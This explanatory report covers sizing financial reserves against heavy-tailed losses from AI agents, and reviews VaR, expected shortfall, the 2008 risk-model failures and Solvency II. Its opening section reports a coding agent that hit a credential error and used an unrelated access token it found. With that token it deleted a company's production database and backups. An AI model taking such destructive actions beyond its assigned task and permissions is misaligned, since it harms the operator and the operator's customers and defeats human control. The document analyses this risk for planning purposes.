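# Sizing financial reserves against heavy-tailed losses from autonomous AI agents

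## What a reserve is for and what makes a loss heavy-tailed

A financial reserve is money that an organisation holds to cover possible future losses. Banks keep reserves against loans that may go bad, and insurers keep them against claims. Companies that run AI agents, and their insurers, now have to size reserves for the losses those agents may cause. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as editing records, running code or moving money, with little or no human review of each step. It is hard to work out how large the reserve should be because most agent failures cost little to fix, but a few could ruin the firm.

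### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, according to the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The next day, the company's founder, Jer Crane, described the sequence of events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing, when it encountered a mismatched login credential. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosts PocketOS's data. It looked for an access token, found one in a file unrelated to its task, and sent a single delete command. Crane had created that token to manage web domains and did not know that it could also be used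 to destroy data. The command deleted the live database and its backups, which were on the same volume, in nine seconds.

On the Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. The newest backup Crane could reach was three months old, and he spent the day helping his clients rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. He expected the billing clean-up to take weeks, and he contacted lawyers.

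Railway keeps separate off-site copies of data in case of disaster, and Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored everything about 30 minutes after its chief executive made contact with Crane. Abdelwahab, in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, adds that a deletion ordered through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, but the route the agent took had no undo. Railway has since made deletions through either route reversible for 48 hours.

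Neither Crane's post nor Railway's account includes a dollar figure for the episode. Suppose, for illustration, that it cost PocketOS $50,000 in labour, fees and lost goodwill, and that permanently losing three months of bookings would have cost $5m. The agent's command would have been the same in both cases. The right size for a reserve against that agent's losses the day before depends on how likely each outcome was, how sure the holder wants to be of surviving the worse one, and who the holder is.

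### Who holds the money

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) divides agent losses into first-party losses, which fall on the policyholder's own systems, data, operations or reputation, and legal liability, which arises when the policyholder's agent harms someone else who then sues. PocketOS faced both, because its own data was missing and its clients had grounds for complaint.

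A firm in that position runs only a few agents and bears the full cost when one fails. Insurance covers part of that cost, but often less than the firm expects. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) gives the example of a cyber insurance programme with a $5m limit (the most it will pay) that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for losses caused by an intruder, so they may not cover an agent that deletes records with valid credentials. On the illustrative figures above, PocketOS would have had to pay at least $4.5m itself.

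An insurer caps each loss with a policy limit and uses premiums from many clients to pay the few who claim. The threat to an insurer is accumulation, the build-up of exposure to a single event across many policies. An executive at the broker Aon, cited by Infosecurity Magazine, said the industry could absorb one $400m loss but not 10,000 connected claims from one AI provider's error. Insurers may also hold more of this exposure than they have charged for. Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, over 90% of it was in "silent coverage", older policies that neither include nor exclude agent failures.

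A model developer such as Anthropic is exposed in a different way. It had no contract to keep car bookings safe, but many separate agents are built on its base model, a general AI model. A defect in that model can bring claims from many parties at once, and the developer has no large pool of unrelated business to offset them. The exposure of agent makers such as Cursor falls somewhere in between. Even the rental firms needed some kind of buffer, since a supplier's agent stopped their business although they had not deployed an agent themselves.

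### Expected and unexpected loss

An insurer or a large operator might have a portfolio of 1,000 deployments, where a deployment is one agent system in use at one organisation. All figures for this portfolio are illustrative. Frequency is the number of losses in a year, here 40 on average, or one for every 25 deployments. Severity is the size of a single loss, here $50,000 on average. Multiplying the two gives an expected loss of $2m a year. Trout and colleagues base their price for agent insurance on the same multiplication, with usage as a third factor, because a firm that runs fleets of agents has more chances to fail than one that summarises the occasional document.

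A reserve consists of a provision and capital. The provision covers the expected loss, a running cost that an operator budgets for and an insurer includes in the premium. Capital is the further sum held for years that turn out worse than expected. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, explain that banks price loans and set provisions to cover the expected loss, then size capital by the distance from that average to a very bad outcome, which the international formula for credit risk places at the 99.9th percentile of losses.

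Nagaraj and Lee argue that capital has no real counterpart for agents, partly because money held in reserve cannot recall a leaked dataset. This seriously limits what a reserve can repair, but leaks also lead to lawsuits and clean-up bills that somebody has to be able to pay.

An average says little about how bad a bad year is. Suppose that the portfolio's possible years look like this:

| Years out of 100 | Total loss in each such year |
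|---|---|
| 90 | $1m |
| 5 | $4m |
| 4 | $10m |
| 1 | $50m |

The average is still $2m. A holder that had only the provision would have money left over in 90 years out of 100 and would fall short in the other ten, by $48m in one of them.

### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) is the amount that losses over a stated period have a stated probability of not exceeding. In the table, 95 years out of 100 cost $4m or less, so the one-year 95% VaR is $4m. The 99% VaR is $10m. A holder who aims to survive 99 years in 100 would therefore keep a reserve of $10m, with $2m as the provision and $8m as capital.

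Expected shortfall (ES) is the average loss in the worst cases beyond a stated level. Acerbi and Tasche define it directly from this idea in *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall*. In the table, four of the worst five years cost $10m each and the other cost $50m, so the 95% ES is their average, $18m. The 99% ES covers only the single worst year, so it is $50m.

The gap between $4m and $18m arises because VaR ignores how far losses exceed it. The 95% VaR is the least a portfolio can lose in its worst 5% of cases, as Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori point out in *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management*, though practitioners often describe it as the most. If the worst year in the table rises from $50m to $500m, both VaR figures stay the same, while the 95% ES goes from $18m to $108m. This sensitivity also makes ES depend on the years about which anyone knows least, since a guess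 about one year in a hundred moved it by $90m here.

VaR's second weakness is that the VaR of combined risks can exceed the sum of their separate VaRs. Consider, again as an illustration, a deployment with a 3% chance a year of losing $1m and no other possible loss. Its 95% VaR is zero, because the chance of a loss is below 5%. Two such deployments, failing independently, have a 5.9% chance of at least one loss, so their combined 95% VaR is $1m. An operator that set its reserve by adding the separate VaRs would hold no capital.

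A risk measure is subadditive if the figure for two risks together is never more than the sum of their separate figures, so merging two portfolios never requires extra money. *Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) makes this one of four properties that a "coherent" measure must have, and VaR does not always have it. Acerbi, Nordio and Sirtori give an example with two bonds that never default in the same year. The 95% VaR is 8.9 for each bond but 27.8 for both together, which is more than the sum of 17.8. ES is 20.9 for each bond and 27.8 for both together, which is less than the sum.

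ES passes in general. The worst 5% of years for the combined portfolio will include some that are not bad for the first risk, so that risk's average loss over those years cannot be higher than its average over its own worst 5%. The same holds for the second risk. The combined ES is the sum of the two risks' average losses over the portfolio's worst years, so it cannot exceed the sum of their separate ES figures. For the pair of deployments above, the 95% ES is $600,000 each and about $1.02m together.

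### The Pareto distribution and the tail index

Everything so far took the chance of a very large loss as known. A heavy tail is a distribution in which very large losses are common enough that a few of them dominate the total, and its standard model is the Pareto distribution:

P(X > x) = (m/x)^a, for x above m

Here X is the size of a loss, m is the smallest loss counted and a is the tail index. If a is 1, a loss ten times larger is ten times rarer. If a is 2, it is a hundred times rarer. The lower the index, the heavier the tail. With an illustrative minimum of $10,000:

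| Tail index a | Chance that a loss exceeds $1m | Mean loss | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $15,000 | finite |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | $20,000 | infinite |
| 1.5 | 1 in 1,000 | $30,000 | infinite |
| 1 | 1 in 100 | infinite | infinite |
| 0.7 | about 1 in 25 | infinite | infinite |

The formula explains why the mean and variance can be infinite. The mean loss equals the area under the curve P(X > x). That area is m between zero and m, and m/(a − 1) beyond m when a is greater than 1, so the mean is am/(a − 1). When a equals 1, the area between m and some larger size c is m × ln(c/m), which grows without limit as c increases, so the mean is infinite. For lower values of a, the area grows even faster. The variance depends on the mean of the squared loss, which weights each point on the curve in proportion to x. The weighted curve falls only as x^(1 − a), so the area under it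 is finite only when a is above 2. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (Chen and Wang, 2024) gives the general rule that the mean of the nth power of a Pareto loss is infinite exactly when a is n or less.

The largest loss makes up a larger share of a year's total when losses are heavy-tailed than when they follow a normal distribution (the bell curve). In a year with 40 losses, the largest makes up about 4% of the total if severities are normal with a mean of $50,000 and a standard deviation of $15,000. If severities are Pareto, it makes up about 7% at a tail index of 3, 15% at 1.5, 27% at 1 and 43% at 0.7. With 4,000 losses, the normal share drops to about 0.05%, but the Pareto share at an index of 0.7 is still about 39%. These figures put the largest loss at its median size and the others at their average.

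No loss can be infinite, because the amount of money in the world is finite. Chen and Wang accept this but answer that models with an infinite mean often fit the data better, and that cutting them off at some maximum can give varying or misleading results. For example, with a minimum of $10,000 and an index of 0.7, the formula gives an average payout of about $240,000 for a policy that pays at most $10m per loss, about $500,000 if the limit is $100m, and about $1m if it is $1bn. The expected loss is finite in every case, but it mostly depends on where the cap is set.

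A low index also complicates the choice between VaR and ES. When the index a is above 1, the ES of a Pareto loss is a/(a − 1) times its VaR at the same level, or 1.5 times at an index of 3, three times at 1.5 and 11 times at 1.1. When the index is 1 or below, as *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) notes, ES can be infinite while VaR remains finite. An infinite ES cannot be used to set a reserve unless a limit caps the loss.

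VaR remains finite when the mean loss is infinite, but spreading risks can then increase it. *An unexpected stochastic dominance* (2022) proves that the average of several independent Pareto losses with an infinite mean is more likely to exceed any given size than a single such loss is. An insurer that takes a tenth of each of ten such risks is therefore worse off than one that takes the whole of one, contrary to the usual argument for insurance that spreading risks makes them safer. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* shows that spreading can still raise VaR at some probability levels even when losses are capped.

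Such low indices occur in practice. Chen and Wang collect published estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for losses from cyber incidents and 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, which include fraud and failed processes. Six of the eight bank business lines had estimates below 1, but the difference from 1 was statistically significant for only two of them, so the estimates are much less certain than they appear.

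### Why agent losses might be heavy-tailed

Cyber and operational losses are the closest comparisons for agent losses, but the similarity does not establish the tail index of agent losses. Trout and colleagues write only that the distribution "could become heavy-tailed" if little effort goes into controlling the extremes. This is a hypothesis based on how agents work, and records of agent losses are still too limited to test it well.

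Speed matters most where damage compounds, for example when other systems copy a corrupted record and act on it. If the damage grows exponentially and the chance of someone stopping it is the same at every moment, severity follows a Pareto distribution exactly, with a tail index equal to the stopping rate divided by the growth rate. If the damage doubles every hour and people take two hours on average to step in, the index is about 0.7. If they take half an hour, it is about 2.9. Abdelwahab observes that an agent tends to keep going after a mistake and sometimes makes things worse while trying to repair them, which would be consistent with compounding damage. Many failures do not compound, however. An agent that deletes files at a steady pace produces a light tail if the chance of someone stopping it is again constant.

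A single command caused PocketOS's loss all at once, and the size of the loss depended on what the token could reach. Broad permissions like these may also produce a heavy tail. If an agent can destroy most of what its operator owns, loss sizes will tend to follow operator sizes, and Chen and Wang list firm sizes among the quantities with a tail index of about 1. Shared base models would make many deployments fail together, which would increase total losses in the worst years even if single losses were moderate.

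Both routes require the damage to be hard to reverse, so an operator has some control over the tail by making damage easier to undo. Railway's 48-hour undo would turn the deletion of a large company's database into a short outage, much as it would for PocketOS. It wouldn't help with a payment that has already left the bank or data that someone has copied.

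## How risk models and bank capital rules failed in 2008

Banks have based capital on VaR since the 1990s. In the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, several large banks lost many times what their models had allowed for, partly because the models used data from calm years and understated how many losses would occur together. Two other faults also contributed: VaR did not measure how large losses could be beyond its chosen level, and banks with similar models sold assets at the same time, which changed the markets that the models described.

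### From price changes to required capital

*The Turner Review*, the UK Financial Services Authority's 2009 report on the crisis, dates VaR to the early 1990s and describes how regulators adopted it to set the capital banks must hold against trading losses. The Basel Committee, a group of central banks and supervisors, sets the international rules, which take effect once each country writes them into its own law. In 1996 the committee agreed to let banks use their own VaR models.

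A bank typically took at least a year of daily price changes, applied them to its current positions, and found the loss it would have exceeded on only 1% of days. It then scaled this one-day figure up to ten days, the time the rules allowed for selling or hedging a position, usually by multiplying by the square root of ten. This is right only if price changes on different days are independent and equally variable. Required capital was the average ten-day figure over the previous 60 trading days times a multiplier of at least three, or the latest ten-day figure if that was higher.

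Suppose a portfolio's daily gains and losses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $1m. The one-day 99% VaR is $2.3m, the ten-day VaR is $7.4m and the required capital is $22m. If volatility triples, the requirement rises to $66m, and the bank has to find another $44m when it is probably already losing money. The Turner Review criticises short data windows for this reason. Measured risk falls after a quiet year, which draws more money into trading, and rises after a volatile year, which drives money out.

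Supervisors checked each model by counting the days on which losses exceeded VaR. A sound 99% model should have two or three such days in a trading year, and supervisors could raise the multiplier to four for a bank that had ten. The size of the loss didn't affect the count, so a one-day loss of 50 times VaR counted as a single breach.

### UBS's super-senior holdings

Most of the losses at UBS, the Swiss bank, came from securities whose risk its VaR model barely captured. UBS bought bonds backed by US subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit records) and packaged them into collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A CDO divides the losses from a pool of assets among layers called tranches. The lowest tranche absorbs the first losses, and the top one, known as super senior, loses money only after the tranches below it are wiped out.

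According to the Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008), UBS kept the super-senior tranches of its CDOs because they paid too little interest to attract buyers, and sold the other tranches. It held $50bn of the super-senior tranches just before the crisis. By mid-2008 it had written down $21.7bn on them, about half of its $42.8bn in total write-downs.

These tranches had AAA ratings, the highest available, and UBS's risk staff treated them as "VaR neutral", so they did not appear in the main internal risk reports. Most business lines also had no limit on how much they could hold. The regulatory capital against the tranches was small too. If their price had a daily standard deviation of 0.02% (an illustrative figure for an asset whose price hardly moves), the steps above would require about $220m of capital for the whole $50bn, or roughly 1% of the eventual write-down.

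Hedges hid more of the exposure because senior managers received net figures, which left out any position the bank considered hedged. Some of those hedges covered losses only up to 2–4% of the position's value. On a $1bn holding that lost 43% of its value, roughly the ratio of UBS's write-down to its holding, a 3% hedge would have paid $30m towards a loss of $430m. Other hedges came from monolines, insurers that specialise in guaranteeing bonds. The commission points out that a monoline became more likely to default as the CDOs it had insured lost value, so this protection was weakest when UBS needed it.

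In its April 2008 report to shareholders, UBS called its reliance on VaR "inappropriate" (Risk.net, *UBS report lists failures in risk management*). A stress test estimates the loss in a chosen bad scenario and is supposed to make up for thin data, but UBS had based both its stress tests and its VaR on the same five years of good conditions. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission found that the bank had considered harsher settings and rejected them as unrealistic. Staff had also assumed they could sell AAA asset-backed securities within a month at an acceptable price. They could not, and UBS wrote down $1.99bn on securities it had counted as a liquidity reserve.

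Even with good data, VaR would have been unsuitable for a super-senior tranche, which earns a little in nearly every year and loses a great deal in a very few. For example, a holding with a 0.5% chance of losing $1bn and no other possible loss has a 99% VaR of zero. Its 97.5% ES is $200m, because the $1bn loss makes up a fifth of the worst 2.5% of outcomes. But if the model's estimate of that chance is 0.001%, the ES drops to $400,000.

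### Goldman Sachs and the 25-sigma days

In August 2007 David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, had to explain why one of the bank's hedge funds had lost 27% of its value since January. He spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". Commentators took this to mean something that happens once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, worked out how often a normal distribution would really produce such losses, assuming 250 trading days a year:

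| Size of daily loss, in standard deviations | Expected frequency |
|---|---|
| 3 | one day in about 3 years |
| 4 | one day in 126 years |
| 5 | one day in about 14,000 years |
| 7 | one day in 3.1 billion years |
| 25 | one day in 1.3 × 10^135 years |

They compare a single 25-sigma day to winning the UK lottery 21 or 22 times in a row.

Real losses have heavier tails than the normal distribution. Dowd and colleagues call this true but irrelevant, since moving the decimal point a hundred places would make no practical difference. Whether it is irrelevant depends on how heavy the tail is. Under a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a tail index of 3, a 25-sigma loss occurs about once in 300 years, which is rare but believable. Two on consecutive days would still take about 20 million years if the days were independent.

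A heavy tail alone therefore does not explain several such days in a row. The standard deviation was probably estimated from quiet months and was far too small. If the true standard deviation had grown tenfold, these were 2.5-sigma days, which even a normal distribution produces about once in 160 trading days. A run of them would suggest that something was pushing prices the same way each day, and by most accounts many funds with similar holdings were selling together that August.

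A reported 25-sigma loss is mostly evidence that the firm's model is wrong. Taleb (2020), in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails*, makes the general point with the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which collapsed in 1998. Two of its partners described the loss as a ten-sigma event, and Taleb uses Bayes' rule to infer which distribution such a loss would point to. Suppose an observer initially puts the odds at a million to one that losses are normally distributed. A ten-sigma loss has a probability of about 1 in 10^23 under the normal distribution and about 1 in 5,000 under the t-distribution above. After seeing such a loss, the observer should put the odds against the normal distribution at more than a trillion to one.

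### How the Gaussian copula joined mortgage defaults

To price or rate a tranche, a bank needs to know how many loans in the pool will default together. A copula is a rule for joining separate probability distributions into a joint one, and the Gaussian copula, which the actuary David Li proposed for credit in 2000, became the standard choice. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate the chance that each loan defaults over the period, say 5%.
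2. Give each loan a random score from a normal distribution, and count the loan as a default if the score falls in the lowest 5% of that distribution.
3. Link the scores so that each pair has a chosen correlation, such as 0.3, and all of them together follow a multivariate normal distribution (the "Gaussian" of the name).
4. Draw the scores many thousands of times, count the defaults in each draw and pass the losses up through the tranches.

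The method was popular because it kept each loan's own default chance and could reduce all the dependence to one number. The weakness lies in what joint normality implies for extremes. For two risks with a correlation of 0.3, the chance that the second goes wrong once the first has done so is:

| Chance of each event on its own | Chance of the second, given the first |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 14% |
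| 1 in 100 | 5.6% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.5% |

The right-hand column keeps falling towards zero as the events become rarer, as it would for any correlation below 1. Statisticians call this zero tail dependence. If the scores instead follow a joint t-distribution with three degrees of freedom and the same correlation, the figure levels off at about 22%. A nationwide fall in house prices is closer to the t-distribution case, because it gives borrowers in every state the same reason to default.

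Tranches magnify any error in the inputs. Consider a very large pool whose top tranche loses money only if more than 20% of the loans default. These figures are illustrative, and all use the Gaussian copula:

| Default chance of each loan | Correlation | Chance that the top tranche loses money |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 1 in 8,800 |
| 5% | 0.1 | 1 in 270 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 1 in 23 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 1 in 16 |

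The pool has the same expected losses in the top three rows, and only the correlation differs. In the last row the correlation is a modest 0.1, but the default chance has doubled. It is easy to underestimate the default chance by that much when all the data come from years of rising house prices. On these numbers, a bad default estimate could do as much damage as a bad correlation estimate. The copula is often blamed for the mortgage losses, but a better copula would not have corrected a bad default estimate.

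A CDO made from mortgage bonds compounded the problem because those bonds were themselves tranches. Each mid-ranking bond had only a thin layer of protection, so a slump deep enough to wipe out one would probably wipe out most. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission notes that the lower tranches of a CDO can therefore erode suddenly in a falling market, and that the rating agencies had not allowed for this. An AAA rating did not mean the same thing for a super-senior tranche as it did for a government bond.

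Standard & Poor's had put the chance that an AAA-rated CDO would default within five years at 0.12%, but about 28% of them did, more than 200 times the forecast rate (Nate Silver, *The Signal and the Noise*, 2012). The Turner Review attributes part of the failure to the fact that the agencies were rating new kinds of security that had no historical record. Bookstaber (2009), a risk manager, told the US Congress that the AAA ratings on mortgage CDOs had led to a severe underestimate of the capital needed to support them.

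### Selling together

The models have a further fault that appears only when many banks use them. Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues warned of it in *An Academic Response to Basel II* (2001), six years before the crisis, when the Basel Committee was revising its rules. They argued that market risk is endogenous, meaning that traders' own actions create part of it. Suppose a bank's traders are at their VaR limit of $10m. If volatility doubles, they have to sell half their holdings to stay within the limit. One bank can do this without much effect on the market. If ten banks with the same data and limits do it in the same week, prices fall further, volatility rises again and all ten have to sell more.

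*An Academic Response to Basel II* warned that value-at-risk rules could cause crashes that would not otherwise occur. Daníelsson and colleagues expected the new rules to make banks' investment decisions more alike during a crisis, which would destabilise the system the rules were meant to protect. They also said that the standard models underestimated the chance of different assets falling together. In a separate paper, Daníelsson (2001) added that statistics from stable periods offer little guidance in a crisis, because people behave differently then.

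The Turner Review, written after the crisis, reached much the same view. It criticises VaR for treating each bank as if its trades did not move the market, and concludes that "systemic risk may be highest when measured risk is lowest". Its figures on haircuts, from the International Monetary Fund, illustrate how much selling a crisis can force. A haircut is the part of a security's value that a lender will not lend against. For AAA-rated CDOs of asset-backed securities, the typical haircut rose from 2–4% in April 2007 to 95% in August 2008, and even the 95% was theoretical, since lenders had stopped accepting CDOs. An investor with $1m could hold $25m of these securities at a 4% haircut but only about $1.05m at 95%, and would have to sell the rest.

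AIG, the American insurance group, ran out of cash in a similar spiral. It had sold credit default swaps, which work like insurance on bonds, and many of them covered super-senior mortgage CDOs. The Turner Review explains that these contracts required AIG to hand over more collateral if its own credit rating fell. The rating agencies downgraded it in September 2008. The collateral calls drained its cash, which made it look less creditworthy and led to more calls. The US Federal Reserve agreed to lend it up to $85bn. Even an accurate forecast of bond defaults would not have captured this risk, because AIG owed the collateral whether or not the bonds had missed a payment.

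### The dispute over whether VaR was to blame

Defenders of VaR blamed the damage on leverage, illiquidity and managers who misused the figure. Philippe Jorion, who wrote a standard textbook on VaR, argued in 2009 that even flawless risk management cannot rule out large losses, and that the models of 2008 failed largely because markets and regulation changed in ways that past data did not reflect. In its response to the Turner Review's list of deficiencies, RiskMetrics Group (2009), which sold VaR software, gave some reasons of its own for setting VaR aside but still saw possible uses for short-term risk measures in capital rules. A bank can also avoid two of the listed faults by calculating VaR from a long record and a heavy-tailed distribution.

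The defence is convincing for AIG. The collateral terms of its swaps ruined the company, and the ten-day trading VaR that banks reported had little to do with its failure.

The Swiss Federal Banking Commission blames UBS's losses on a chain of strategic decisions and a lack of scepticism, and says that no single factor explains them. Some competitors with similar models began cutting their exposure to US housing in the third quarter of 2006, while UBS kept adding to its holdings until mid-2007. UBS's own analysts published research pointing to trouble in subprime mortgages, though they did not expect AAA securities to suffer. Headquarters lent to the trading desks on the same favourable terms whatever they bought, and set no hard limit on the size of the balance sheet until mid-2007.

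But the commission also found that the low capital requirement was in line with international practice. A bank with honest, attentive managers who followed the rules carefully would have held just as little capital against the same $50bn. Leverage was not a separate cause, because the VaR-based rule allowed UBS to carry such a large position on so little capital. The defence of VaR is therefore much stronger as a daily guide for traders than as the basis of a reserve.

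### The repairs

The Basel Committee's first fix, in 2009, required banks to calculate a second figure, stressed VaR, by applying price changes from a 12-month period of severe stress to their current positions. Banks had to hold capital for the sum of the ordinary and stressed figures. This compensates for data from a calm period if the records include a suitable bad year. It would have helped much less with subprime CDOs in 2006, because they had never been through a bad year. Bookstaber discusses the related idea of using a very long window that covers several crises, but he doubts that VaR can measure crisis risk at all, because the relationships between securities change in a crisis.

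A larger reform, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), replaces 99% VaR with 97.5% ES, calibrated to a period of stress. For normally distributed losses, the two measures are almost identical: ES is 2.34 standard deviations and VaR is 2.33. The gap widens as the tail gets heavier. For Pareto losses, the 97.5% ES is 1.1 times the 99% VaR at a tail index of 3, 1.6 times at 1.5 and 4.8 times at 1.1. The reform also replaces the uniform ten-day horizon with periods of 10 to 120 days, depending on how hard an asset is to sell. But the bank still has to estimate how likely the largest losses are.

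The leverage ratio avoids that problem by using no risk model. A bank divides its core capital by its total exposure, giving a mortgage CDO and a government bond the same weight, and the result must be at least 3%. UBS's $50bn of super-senior tranches would have required $1.5bn of capital, nearly seven times the illustrative VaR-based figure but only 7% of the write-down. Because the ratio doesn't vary with risk, it also makes safe assets relatively expensive to hold, so regulators intend it as a backstop to the risk-based rules. *Bulletin 2025-41* (2025), from the OCC, the US bank regulator, gives this as the reason for relaxing the American version for the largest banks.

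As of early December 2026, the EU, the UK and the US do not yet base capital for trading losses on expected shortfall (ES). The EU has applied every other part of the current Basel standards since January 2025, but it has repeatedly postponed the market-risk rules as other countries fell behind, according to the Council of the EU. The European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules* sets the start date at 1 January 2027, unless the Parliament or the Council objects, and includes a multiplier for the first three years. AFME (2026), a lobby group for banks, says the multiplier will offset any rise in capital requirements until the end of 2029. The rules after that are unsettled. Wilkes (2026), in *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, reported on 3 December that banks were asking for more credit for diversification across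 asset classes, which would again make their capital requirements depend on a correlation assumption.

The UK will apply most of the new standards from 1 January 2027. The only exception HM Treasury lists is that the rules for banks using their own market-risk models start a year later. Those banks can keep their existing model permissions during 2027 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Implementation of Basel 3.1*, 2026). In June, the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises UK banks, was still consulting on changes to the model rules (Regulation Tomorrow, *PRA consults on adjustments to its market risk internal model approach*, 2026).

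In March 2026, US regulators proposed replacing their VaR-based measure with one based on ES, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026). This part of the proposal would apply only to banks with significant trading activity (OCC, *News Release 2026-16*, 2026). Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected the central bank to finalise the rules that month (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026).

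The US has loosened its leverage ratio requirement for the largest banks. Until this year, they needed a 2% buffer on top of the 3% minimum described in KPMG's *Enhanced Supplementary Leverage Ratio*. Since April, the buffer has been half of each bank's surcharge for systemic importance, capped at 1% for subsidiary banks, according to the ABA Banking Journal's *Agencies approve revised supplementary leverage ratio standards for largest banks* (2025). A parent company with a 2% surcharge now needs 4% in total, down from 5%.

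ES is now the accepted risk measure, but not every bank that could build its own capital models around it has chosen to. Switzerland and Canada already apply the new market-risk rules. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that UBS and the Bank of Montreal, two of the first banks to have that option, both chose the regulators' standard formula instead.

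### Which faults could recur for agents

Relying on data from calm years is the fault most likely to recur. In the illustrative portfolio of 1,000 deployments, losses are only $1m in 90 years out of 100, so an operator with five years of records has a 59% chance of having seen only $1m years. An operator in that position would set its provision at half the true expected loss and have no sign that worse years were possible. Old records may also reflect a different risk, because developers often replace base models and operators tend to give agents wider permissions as they come to trust them. Stressed VaR cannot correct for this until agents have been through a bad year, and subprime CDOs were in roughly the same position in 2006.

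A reserve model can easily understate how likely agents are to fail together. In an ordinary month most agent failures are unrelated, so a correlation estimated from ordinary months will be low. A Gaussian copula using that correlation would assign almost no probability to several hundred deployments failing in the same week, even though a defect in a shared base model could cause that.

An insurer's policy limits give it a protection that UBS lacked. If it writes 1,000 policies, each with an illustrative limit of $10m per year, it cannot owe more than $10bn a year in claims, even if its model's probabilities are wrong. Like the leverage ratio, this total requires no estimate of frequency or correlation. It is far too large to hold as a reserve, but a similar total would have revealed a position like UBS's, which grew to $50bn outside the main risk reports. An operator that bears its own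 losses has no such ceiling unless it restricts what its agents can reach.

Operators could easily repeat UBS's mistake with hedges. If a firm leaves its agents out of its risk reports because it has cyber insurance, and the policy pays only a small part of a loss, the firm must bear the rest of a loss that its reports left out. A base-model developer's promise to compensate its customers could fail as the monolines' guarantees did, because a defect serious enough to trigger the promise would bring claims from every customer at once.

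Forced selling is a weaker parallel for AI agents, since a loss such as a deleted database doesn't force anyone to sell assets. Agents that trade or move money are an exception, because those built on the same base model may react to the same news in the same way. Insurers could also act alike. If they all price agent cover with the same vendor's model, they will probably all charge too little until the first large loss and then withdraw together, leaving operators without cover when the need for it has become clear.

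## How Solvency II turns a survival target into an amount of money

Solvency II, which took effect in January 2016, requires insurers in the EU to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. It calculates this amount as the VaR of an insurer's whole business at 99.5% over one year. The bank rules in force before 2008 also used VaR, but at 99% over ten days and only for trading.

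### The one-in-200 rule

The required amount is the Solvency Capital Requirement (SCR). *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*, from the EU insurance authority EIOPA, gives its legal definition as the 99.5% one-year VaR of the insurer's "basic own funds", which are roughly its assets minus its liabilities. The insurer values its balance sheet today and estimates the fall in own funds that it has only a 0.5% chance of exceeding over the next twelve months. If its own funds exactly equal that figure, it can still pay its policyholders after a one-in-200 year, but has nothing left over.

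For existing policies, the SCR covers only unexpected losses, because the provision covers the expected ones. Under Solvency II, the provision consists of a best estimate and a risk margin. The best estimate is the probability-weighted average of future payments. The risk margin is the cost of funding the capital that another insurer would need to take over the policies. If the policies would tie up $50m of capital for one more year and capital costs 6% a year, the risk margin is $3m.

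A one-year horizon still includes claims that take longer than a year to settle. If a customer sues in December over something an agent did in June, the insurer raises its provision by the expected cost of the case, so its own funds fall that year even if the court takes four years to decide.

### The square-root formula

Most insurers calculate the SCR with a standard formula, which starts with a separate charge for each risk. Some charges equal the loss from a prescribed shock, such as a fall in share prices. Others are a multiple of the insurer's volume of business. For general liability policies, for example, the rules set the standard deviation of losses on new business at 14% of premiums and the charge at three times that, so an insurer with $10m of premiums needs $4.2m of capital before any credit for diversification.

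The insurer then combines the charges:

SCR = √( Σ r_ij × C_i × C_j )

C_i is the charge for risk i, r_ij is the correlation between risks i and j, and the sum runs over every pair, including each risk with itself. Regulators set the correlations. Suppose an insurer has charges of $40m for its non-life policies (property, liability and so on) and $30m for market risk. The correlation between the two is 0.25.

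1. Square each charge: 1,600 and 900.
2. Add twice the correlation times the two charges: 2 × 0.25 × 40 × 30 = 600.
3. Take the square root of the total, 3,100, which gives $55.7m.

The two charges add up to $70m, so the diversification credit is $14.3m. The requirement would be $50m if the correlation were zero, and the full $70m if it were 1.

### When the formula is exact and when it fails

The formula is exact if losses are jointly normal. The 99.5% VaR of a normal loss is 2.58 standard deviations above its mean, and standard deviations combine by this same square-root rule, so the amounts above the mean do too. The same argument holds, with a different multiplier, for every other elliptical distribution, a family in which any combination of the risks has the same shape. This family includes the joint t-distribution, so heavy tails alone do not make the formula inexact. Skewed losses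 do, and insurance losses are usually skewed because a policy can cost the insurer many times its premium but never less than zero.

In *Solvency II* (2008), Pfeifer and Strassburger tested the formula on losses simple enough that they could calculate the true requirement. One case had two independent losses, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The charge for each is 0.495, and the formula combines the two charges into 0.700. The true requirement is 0.900, so the formula is 22% too low. Across their pairs of independent losses, the formula ranged from 25% too low to 11% too high, and skewness did not predict the direction of the error.

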